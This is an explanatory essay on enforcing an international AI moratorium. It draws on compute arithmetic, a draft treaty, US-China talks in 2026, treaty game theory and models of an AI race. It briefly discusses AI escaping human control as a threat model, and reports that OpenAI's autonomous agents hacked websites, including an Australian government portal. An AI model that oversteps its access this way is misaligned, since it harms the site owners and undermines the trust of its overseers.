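# Can international AI agreements be enforced? The evidence from climate treaties, game theory and the verification of AI training

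## What an AI moratorium would require of states

An AI moratorium is an agreement between states to stop training AI systems above a stated limit, either for a fixed period or until the parties lift it. No such agreement exists, but the idea has gained support within the AI industry during 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

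Many supporters of a moratorium fear that an AI system much more capable than people could escape human control, and some think it could kill everyone. Whether governments would keep to a moratorium they had signed is a narrower question, and it can be asked even by those who dispute these fears. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence comes from related cases, such as climate treaties, arms control and laboratory games, and from engineering work on how inspectors could check a data centre.

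### Training, inference and the chips that both need

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers set the weights through a computation called a training run, which starts from random values. They show the model a passage of text with the next token (a word or piece of a word) hidden, have it guess the token, measure how far off the guess was, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In a later part of the run, companies usually train the model on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

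The amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model depends mainly on the number of weights, N, and the number of tokens of training text, D. Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation puts the total at 6 × N × D FLOP. For each weight and token, two operations go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to correct the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

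Nvidia's H100, which researchers often use as a yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, though in practice it might deliver 40 per cent of that. At that reduced rate, one chip would need about 95 years for the run just described, and a thousand chips would need five weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so companies usually put them in the same building, with fast cabling and a large power supply. This concentration is the main reason people think outsiders could monitor training.

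Inference means running a finished model to get answers from it, and it takes roughly 2 × N operations per token. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much computation as about six billion such answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs many chips for inference, and these are mostly the same chips used for training, so a building full of H100s could be used to serve customers or to train a successor model. Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model produce answers and then scoring them.

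### The vocabulary of agreements

Suppose forty households share a well and, in a dry summer, agree to stop watering their lawns. Participation means joining such an agreement and staying in it, so if thirty households sign, ten are outside. Compliance means doing what the agreement requires after signing, which here means leaving the lawn unwatered. A household that never signed and keeps watering is free-riding, because it benefits from the water its neighbours save without saving any itself. One that signed but secretly waters at night has defected, meaning it has broken the agreement to gain an advantage. Defection can also be open. Verification is how the others find out, perhaps by reading the water meters. Enforcement is what they do in response, from snubbing the household to shutting off its water, and the word also covers pressure on households that stayed outside the agreement.

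An agreement's depth is how far it makes its parties depart from what they would have done anyway. A promise not to water the lawn during a week of rain would have no depth, even though compliance would be perfect.

The comparison with the well understates how much cheating could harm those who comply. When a neighbour cheats, the others lose a little water. A state that secretly trained a much stronger model might gain a military or economic lead over the states that had held back, so the fear of being the only one to comply could be as strong as the temptation to cheat.

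### What international law supplies

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and most treaties let a party withdraw, often after a few months' notice. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only where both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings. When the court ruled for Nicaragua and against the United States in 1986, the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance. China has the same veto. Any enforcement against the two countries that matter most to AI would therefore have to come from other states acting on their own initiative.

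Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the main climate treaty, each country sets its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Countries must report on their progress, but the treaty sets no penalty for missing a target. The draft terms for an AI moratorium would require considerably more of states.

### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

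The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the governance team of a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement centres on two compute thresholds, amounts of computing above which a training run would be monitored or forbidden. The thresholds in the table come from the paper, and the times are calculated from the H100 speed assumed above.

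| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years | More than 29 days |

The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, which is why there is a column for 16 chips. A cluster of that size would take years to reach the upper limit (about half as long in faster 8-bit arithmetic). Governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, and track each new one from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

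Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough that a developer could not repeat either run, though people could go on using existing models. The team chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and because a limit set too high could not be corrected once someone had trained such a system.

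A limit on computing alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. The draft relies on an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances general AI. This is probably harder to check, because ideas don't use electricity that inspectors could measure. The team argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering could cover them.

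An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The team keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but still wants nearly every country to join because those outside the agreement could catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months; if both countries paused without global enforcement, another developer might do so in perhaps a couple of years. Those estimates date from 2025 and depend on the gaps between the leading models at that time.

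Members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stay out. If a state were building superintelligence, they would use diplomacy and sanctions first, then unspecified "other means" of disrupting the project. The draft sets no end date. Members would lift the restrictions once conditions were safe, for instance after years of solved problems in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend). The team thinks this could take decades.

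Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the required surveillance could help an authoritarian government. They add that a withdrawing state might advance quickly because the chips would stay in service. They also say that the political will is missing, so they propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

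### Plan A and the choice of what to limit

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. The plan proposes a package of policies, including an international effort to pace frontier AI development. Lifland and colleagues at the project define pacing as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. In Plan A, international coordination comes before any serious domestic regulation.

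By August the group had begun to doubt that order. Its members now suggest that the United States might start with domestic rules and bring in other countries later, and they have drafted a separate, tentative set of such rules. A government could begin by temporarily pausing improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. It could then let companies resume training if they devoted, say, 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work whose code and results they published. Alternatively, it could bar companies from using their newest models to automate AI research until about nine months after those models finished training. Under the most ambitious proposal, independent assessors would judge whether a company stays below a set level of risk, for example a 1 per cent chance of existential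 catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues regard these rules as promising for an international agreement too, with some changes. A treaty based on them would require a different kind of trust from the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which an inspector has to establish that no large training run took place. Under an allocation rule, someone has to establish how a company divided its chips among different uses, and the domestic version gives that job to auditors with extensive access inside the company. Beijing and Washington seem unlikely to admit each other's auditors on those terms, though each might accept its own auditors plus some outside check.

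The two groups also disagree about whether it is useful for one country to pause first. Scher and colleagues argue that the main effect of the United States pausing alone would be to give China the lead after a few months. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn partly by copying the outputs of American models and could also steal the models, so slower American progress would slow China as well. The more China's progress depends on American work, which is a factual question, the less the United States would lose by pausing without a treaty.

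### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China are discussing something much smaller than a moratorium. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

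OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If they had entered Chinese infrastructure, the US would have needed a way to assure China that nobody had ordered an attack, which the incident channel could provide. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also does not limit either country's AI training.

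On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He added that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The US broadcaster VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the military understanding, and neither government has publicly explained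 how anyone would monitor compliance with it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, whose themes include new technologies. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* dates the summit to 14 and 15 December. As of early December, the summit had not yet produced any result.

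Neither government has offered to slow down. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to reduce the pace. Later that month Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

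Beijing's language is softer. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering" and urged all parties to promote open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). His response rejects the argument but does not mention China's own future pace. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

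Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". On the present record that seems right. Still, a hotline and an exchange of testing methods are roughly the first steps in the staged approach that Scher and colleagues propose, and political will can change faster than inspectors can learn to count chips. Even if it did change, a moratorium could fail because states refused to join, did not comply, broke the rules undetected, or faced no response when caught. These problems are connected, since a government that expects others to cheat undetected has less reason to join or comply.

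## Game theory of treaties that no one can enforce from above

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since about 1990, economists have used it to work out when countries with no authority above them would join an environmental treaty and stay in it. Their models describe pollution, so they leave out the military side of AI. But a government deciding whether to sign an AI moratorium must similarly judge whether it would be better off joining or staying out while the others comply.

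### The prisoner's dilemma, played once and repeatedly

Suppose two countries share a polluted lake, and each can remove either one or two units of pollution. Each unit removed is worth 1 to each country, whichever of them removes it. Removing q units costs q²/2, so one unit costs 0.5 and two cost 2. If both countries remove one unit, each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If both remove two, each gets 4 − 2 = 2, which both prefer. But if one country removes one unit and its neighbour removes two, the first gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the neighbour gets 3 − 2 = 1. A country does better by removing one unit whatever its neighbour does, so two self-interested governments each remove one and end up with 1.5.

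Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if both kept quiet. Signing a treaty doesn't solve the problem by itself, because signing doesn't change the payoffs.

The two countries can sustain cooperation if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each removes two units until the other fails to, and then removes only one unit every year after that. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. A government that cheats gains 0.5 in the first year (2.5 instead of 2) and loses 0.5 in every later year (1.5 instead of 2). If it gives next year a weight of δ relative to this year, the later losses add up to 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which outweighs the gain when δ is above one half. With an interest rate of 5 per cent, δ is about 0.95, well above one half, so cooperation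 holds.

The "year" in this calculation stands for the time the other side needs to notice and respond. With δ at 0.95, cheating would have to go unnoticed for about fourteen years to leave the cheater better off. That allows more time for detection than one might expect, but it assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater at the end. A state that had secretly gained a large lead in AI might be impossible to punish by then.

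Dai observes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has shaped much of the research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. This research treats institutions as useful mainly because they tell states who has complied, so that states know when to retaliate and whom to trust.

### Ten countries and one treaty

With more than two countries, some may join a treaty while others stay out. In the standard definition, a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

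Suppose there are ten identical countries with the same benefits and costs as the two on the lake. Each gets a benefit equal to Q, the total abatement (pollution removed) by all ten, and pays q²/2 for its own abatement q. A country acting alone abates until the cost of a little more, q per unit (the derivative of q²/2), equals its own benefit of 1 per unit, so it chooses q = 1. If all ten do this, Q is 10 and each country's net benefit is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

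The k members of a coalition choose what is best for them jointly. A unit of abatement is worth k to them together, so each member abates k, while each outsider still abates 1. If all ten countries join, Q is 100 and each gets 100 − 50 = 50, more than five times as much as without cooperation. But any member would then gain by leaving alone. The other nine would cut back to 9 each and the leaver to 1, so Q would be 82 and the leaver would get 82 − 0.5 = 81.5.

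To find which coalitions last, write the payoffs for any k. Total abatement is k² + (10 − k), so

- a member gets M(k) = k² + 10 − k − k²/2 = k²/2 − k + 10
- an outsider gets O(k) = k² + 10 − k − 1/2 = k² − k + 9.5

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing k − 1 members. It stays if M(k) is at least O(k − 1), and the difference is

M(k) − O(k − 1) = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

This is negative for every k above 3, so members leave any coalition of four or more. At k = 3 it is exactly zero, and the usual convention is that a country with nothing to gain stays put. An outsider joins k members if M(k + 1) is greater than O(k). The same formula, with k + 1 in place of k, gives −k(k − 2)/2, which is negative at k = 3. A coalition of three therefore meets both conditions, and no larger one does. (A pair is also stable, because an outsider would gain nothing by joining it.)

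| Members | Total abatement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A country that leaves the coalition of three saves 4 in abatement costs. But the two remaining members also abate less, so total abatement falls from 16 to 12 and the country that left loses 4 in benefits. A country that leaves the coalition of ten saves 49.5 and loses only 18. As a coalition grows, each member's abatement costs rise faster than the benefits it would lose by leaving.

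The number of countries cancels out of the stability formula, so with 200 countries the largest stable coalition would still have three members. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) uses a similar model and also gets coalitions of two or three, regardless of the number of countries or the severity of the damage. When he allows several coalitions at once, ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price (what emitters pay per ton of CO2) reaches a fifth of the efficient level.

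The theory dates from the early 1990s. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that profitable and stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded from each of two models that treaties can do little to improve on the non-cooperative outcome when many countries share the resource.

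Barrett did find that large coalitions can be stable, but mainly when they achieve little. In his first model, the benefit of each further unit of abatement shrinks as the total rises. If abatement is also cheap, countries do most of what is worthwhile without any treaty. Many can then sign, because membership requires little extra of them and leaving would save them little. When the gain from cooperation is large, the treaty would make countries do much more than they would alone, so the incentive to free-ride is strongest. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works.

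If the game is repeated and all ten countries follow the grim strategy, full cooperation holds for any δ above one half, as it did for the two countries on the lake. But the other nine would have little reason to carry out the punishment after one country cheats. They would get 41.5 each if they continued to cooperate without it, and 9.5 each if they stopped cooperating, as the grim strategy requires. They therefore have good reason to forgive the cheat or go on as nine, and a country that expects this won't fear the threat. Barrett's second model is an infinitely repeated game that allows only punishments the countries would not want to renegotiate when the time came. Under this restriction, the pessimistic result returns.

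### Compliance and depth

This seems at odds with the usual view among international lawyers that states mostly keep their treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) defends a careful version of that view. It concedes that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance, because there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But it argues that it is reasonable to assume states tend to comply. Governments choose which treaties to sign, usually after long bargaining among their own departments. Once a treaty is in force, following it becomes routine, and an official who proposes to break it has to persuade colleagues who regard it as law.

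Chayes and Chayes argue that most failures to comply with treaties are not deliberate. Treaty language is often vague. GATT, the main trade agreement of the time, banned import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection, the Nixon administration got Japanese producers to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. It was unclear whether this broke the rules. Some governments also lack the means to comply. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes money and competent officials. Large social or economic changes also take years, so a state may seem to be breaking a treaty when it is still partway through the changes required. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which most drivers exceed slightly without the system breaking down. They favour clearer rules, technical help and openness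 over sanctions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no increase among orchestras that now rehearse less, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the parties to break. So compliance may be high because most treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway.

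Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

The ten countries above show the same pattern. Suppose a treaty requires each of them to abate m units. A country that secretly drops to 1 while the rest comply gains (m − 1)²/2. This gain from cheating is 0.5 when the treaty requires 2 units and 40.5 when it requires 10, which is 81 times as large. The value of the treaty to each country rises less than fivefold, from 8.5 to 40.5. A shallow treaty can still be worth having, because a penalty of just over 0.5 would get all ten countries to abate 2 units. Their total of 20 is more than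 the deeper coalition of three achieves.

Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, commitments did become deeper, and enforcement became stronger too. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but the World Trade Organization removed that veto in the 1990s. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms agreements had no enforcement provisions, including those that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to know what Moscow would have done without the agreements. That is a fair reply, but it makes their thesis harder to refute.

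Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. The rules adopted in 1978 instead required separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater from mixing with oil, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the argument for openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since violations became visible and expensive at the same time, we can't tell from this case which change mattered more. Still, the new rules made compliance much easier to check by changing what was regulated, and other treaties may be able to do the same.

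Downs and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of what high compliance proves. Chayes and Chayes support part of it when they observe that states which doubt one another's compliance may settle for a looser agreement. A moratorium that stopped the leading companies from training larger models would be very deep, so the average treaty's good record is a poor guide to whether states would comply with it. Lack of capacity would also be a weak excuse for Washington or Beijing, because each has only a few such companies to regulate.

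### Nordhaus's climate club

If a treaty's own benefits can't hold a large coalition together, members could offer some other benefit for joining. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, proposes a club whose members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, for example $25 per ton of CO2. Members also charge a uniform tariff of a few per cent on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content, because the tariff's purpose is to get countries to join.

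Nordhaus calls such a tariff an external penalty because it comes from a relationship separate from the climate problem. A member that retaliates by polluting more harms itself and every other member, but a small tariff leaves the country that imposes it slightly better off, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. Members therefore have a reason to carry out the threat, unlike in the case of the nine countries and the grim strategy.

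In his example for the United States, the other high-income countries have already joined at a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings it $36.7 billion in trade gains because it can then levy the tariff on the remaining outsiders. Overall, the tariff makes joining $44.1 billion a year better for the United States than staying out.

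Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. His program started with some set of members and repeatedly picked a random group of regions to switch sides. It kept the switch if every region in the group gained, and stopped when no such switch remained. With no tariff, nobody joined at any price. At a carbon price of $25 or less, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff failed to bring everyone in. A higher carbon price raises the cost of membership steeply but leaves the cost of the tariff unchanged, so at some point countries prefer to pay the tariff, and the problem of depth recurs even in a treaty with enforcement.

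The results depend heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to permit the tariffs and ban retaliation, but large outsiders would have to accept the ban. A club that started small would have little trade to withhold and would be vulnerable to retaliatory tariffs. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to work would be credible or legitimate, and prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Tariffs also raise prices for consumers inside the club, as the Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* points out. Nordhaus warns that his scheme could damage the open trading system, and he presents it as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal.

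Changing the club's design might address some of these objections. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a net-zero date of 2055 and possibly lower tariffs for developing countries with low emissions, but no such concessions for the largest emitters. This should make the club look fairer, but a large outsider could still retaliate.

The chip export controls that Scher and colleagues propose against outsiders are also an external penalty in Nordhaus's sense. Unlike his tariff, they reduce sales for companies in the countries that impose them, and those companies would lobby to end them. A chip embargo may still be the better tool against a state that wants to train large models, since it takes away the chips needed for training as well as penalizing the state for staying outside the agreement.

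### What the pessimistic result depends on

The coalition of three follows from several assumptions, the most important of which is what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In the example, it expects the other nine to go on cooperating. If it expected them to stop, leaving would bring it 9.5 instead of 81.5, and the full coalition would be stable. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the "small stable coalitions" of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco with a more optimistic school that expects a grand coalition, and much of the disagreement depends on this assumption. Countries could try to create the expectation that cooperation would end by adding a clause under which the treaty lapses if any major party withdraws. But each of the nine would lose 32 if the treaty lapsed, so the leaver might reasonably expect them to sign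 a new one.

The example also assumes that countries can't pay each other. Nine committed members could pay the tenth 31.5 to join, which would match the 81.5 it gets outside. Each of the nine would contribute 3.5 and keep 46.5, still more than the 41.5 they get without it. But each of them would rather be the country that receives the payment. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only if some members commit themselves to staying. Nordhaus adds that however the gains are divided, some countries can do better by agreeing on a different division. If three regions share 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80. In a later work, *The Structure of International Environmental Agreements* (1998), Carraro still thought agreement by every country unlikely, even with payments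 and bargaining over several issues at once.

Damage in the example rises smoothly, so one country's departure makes things a little worse for everyone. Suppose instead that disaster strikes once total pollution passes a certain point, and the countries are right at that point. A country that left would then bring the disaster on itself, so it would have good reason to stay. Many people who favour a moratorium see the danger from AI roughly this way. Nordhaus did not model such a threshold, but he remarks that an agreement might then survive the loss of any one country and still be unstable when several come and go. The threshold also restrains only governments that believe in it and think they know where it is.

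These coalition models assume that a country is either in or out of a treaty, that everyone can see which, and that members do what they agreed to do. Barrett argues in his 2008 article that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. The models cover only participation, which probably makes them too optimistic for AI, because a state could sign a moratorium and train in secret.

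These models may be too pessimistic about AI, however, because fewer countries may be involved. In Nordhaus's simplest model, countries acting alone achieve a fraction of the efficient carbon price equal to the sum of their squared shares of the world economy. That fraction is 10 per cent for ten equal countries, about 12 per cent for the real distribution of GDP, and 50 per cent for two equal countries. A stable coalition of three is too small when there are ten polluters, but it would include everyone if only three countries could train the most advanced AI models. By that measure, a moratorium is an easier problem than climate change, at least until more countries catch up.

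But a country that leaves one of these coalitions gains only money, whereas in models of an AI race it can also gain power over the others.

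## Models of an AI race and of an agreed pause

A state that broke an AI moratorium might gain permanent power within months. By contrast, the other parties to a climate treaty have years to respond to a breach, because carbon dioxide builds up over decades.

Other differences from climate change make agreement easier. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that both conditions would hold for a pause between the two leading AI powers. An AI system that escaped control could also harm the state that built it as badly as anyone else, which gives that state a selfish reason for caution. A polluter mostly lacks this reason because it suffers only a small part of the damage it causes.

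### A race between two states

Suppose two equally capable states each decide whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state's payoff is V if it wins and −L if it loses. With probability p, racing ends in a catastrophe and both states get −D instead. For now, p is the same whether one state races or both do. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins unless the catastrophe happens. If both race, they are equally likely to win. The last two columns of the table use V = L = 10 and D = 100.

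| The state | Its rival | The state's payoff | p = 5% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | (1 − p)V − pD | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Races | Races | (1 − p)(V − L)/2 − pD | −5 | −15 |
| Holds back | Races | −(1 − p)L − pD | −14.5 | −23.5 |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when (1 − p)V is greater than pD, or when p is below V/(V + D). If the rival races, racing is better by (1 − p)(V + L)/2 (the second-to-last row minus the last). This difference is always positive, and it does not depend on D because the state is exposed to the catastrophe either way.

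With these numbers, winning the race alone is worth the danger only if the risk is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, neither wants to race if the other holds back, but each would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would give it −15 and holding back −23.5. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which it is stable for both to hold back or for both to race.

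Whether a government does better by holding back depends on the chance, x, that its rival also holds back. At a risk of 15 per cent, holding back gives an average payoff of −23.5(1 − x) and racing gives −6.5x − 15(1 − x), so holding back is better when x is above 57 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, x needs to be only about 23 per cent.

Below the line, a treaty must therefore make racing less attractive, for instance through penalties. Above it, each government mainly needs assurance that the other is complying, which verification might provide even without penalties.

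### Leaders, laggards and the danger of war

Research on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier paper as finding that competition pushes teams to skimp on safety, and that knowing a great deal about a rival's progress makes this worse. In the 2016 model, a catastrophe is no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy.

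Roussel and colleagues drop that limit. In their model, a state can race or pause. Racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the state wins. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of C, which can be much greater than 1.

If the two states are level, the loser gets nothing, and small differences in capability usually decide the race, the formulas give three ranges of C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. The simpler game above lacks this last range, which appears here because a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely, so its own caution lowers the total risk.

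The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C passed about 1.4, it would pause whatever its rival did, since it would probably win anyway. The laggard would join the pause only if C were above 3.6. Between those values, the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If China is somewhat behind, as most people assume, Beijing would need to fear catastrophe more than Washington does before a pause served its interest.

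The model probably makes a moratorium look too attractive, because it assumes that two states that pause can still reach superintelligence more safely and enjoy its full value. That assumption fits a delay for safety work better than a halt that might last decades. At a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is stable in this model if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. In the simpler game, where holding back means giving up the prize, it must be 5.7 times as bad.

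*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from an assumption made by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If Chinese and Russian leaders believed this, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyber operations or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. A technology that could defeat a superpower's forces would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, and even under control it would concentrate enormous power within the owner's country.

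*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The danger of war matters most to a government that isn't very worried about losing control of AI. In the simple game, racing alone was worth 4.5 when the risk of losing control was 5 per cent. If racing alone also brought a 5 per cent chance of a war that counted as a loss of 100, its value would fall by 5 to −0.5, and it would no longer be worthwhile.

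Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma. But a race can be bad for both sides and still be a prisoner's dilemma, as in the 5 per cent column of the table. In a trust dilemma, racing alone must also be worse for a state than mutual restraint. Because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, much of their case rests on the risks of war and concentrated power. The risk of concentrated power might not deter leaders who expect to hold it.

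### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic. He models a race already under way, in which each side assumes its rival will accelerate and the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of each side's decision, as D did in the row where the rival races, and a greater danger does not deter either side. Tan also expects that disasters short of the worst ("warning shots") would fail to slow the race.

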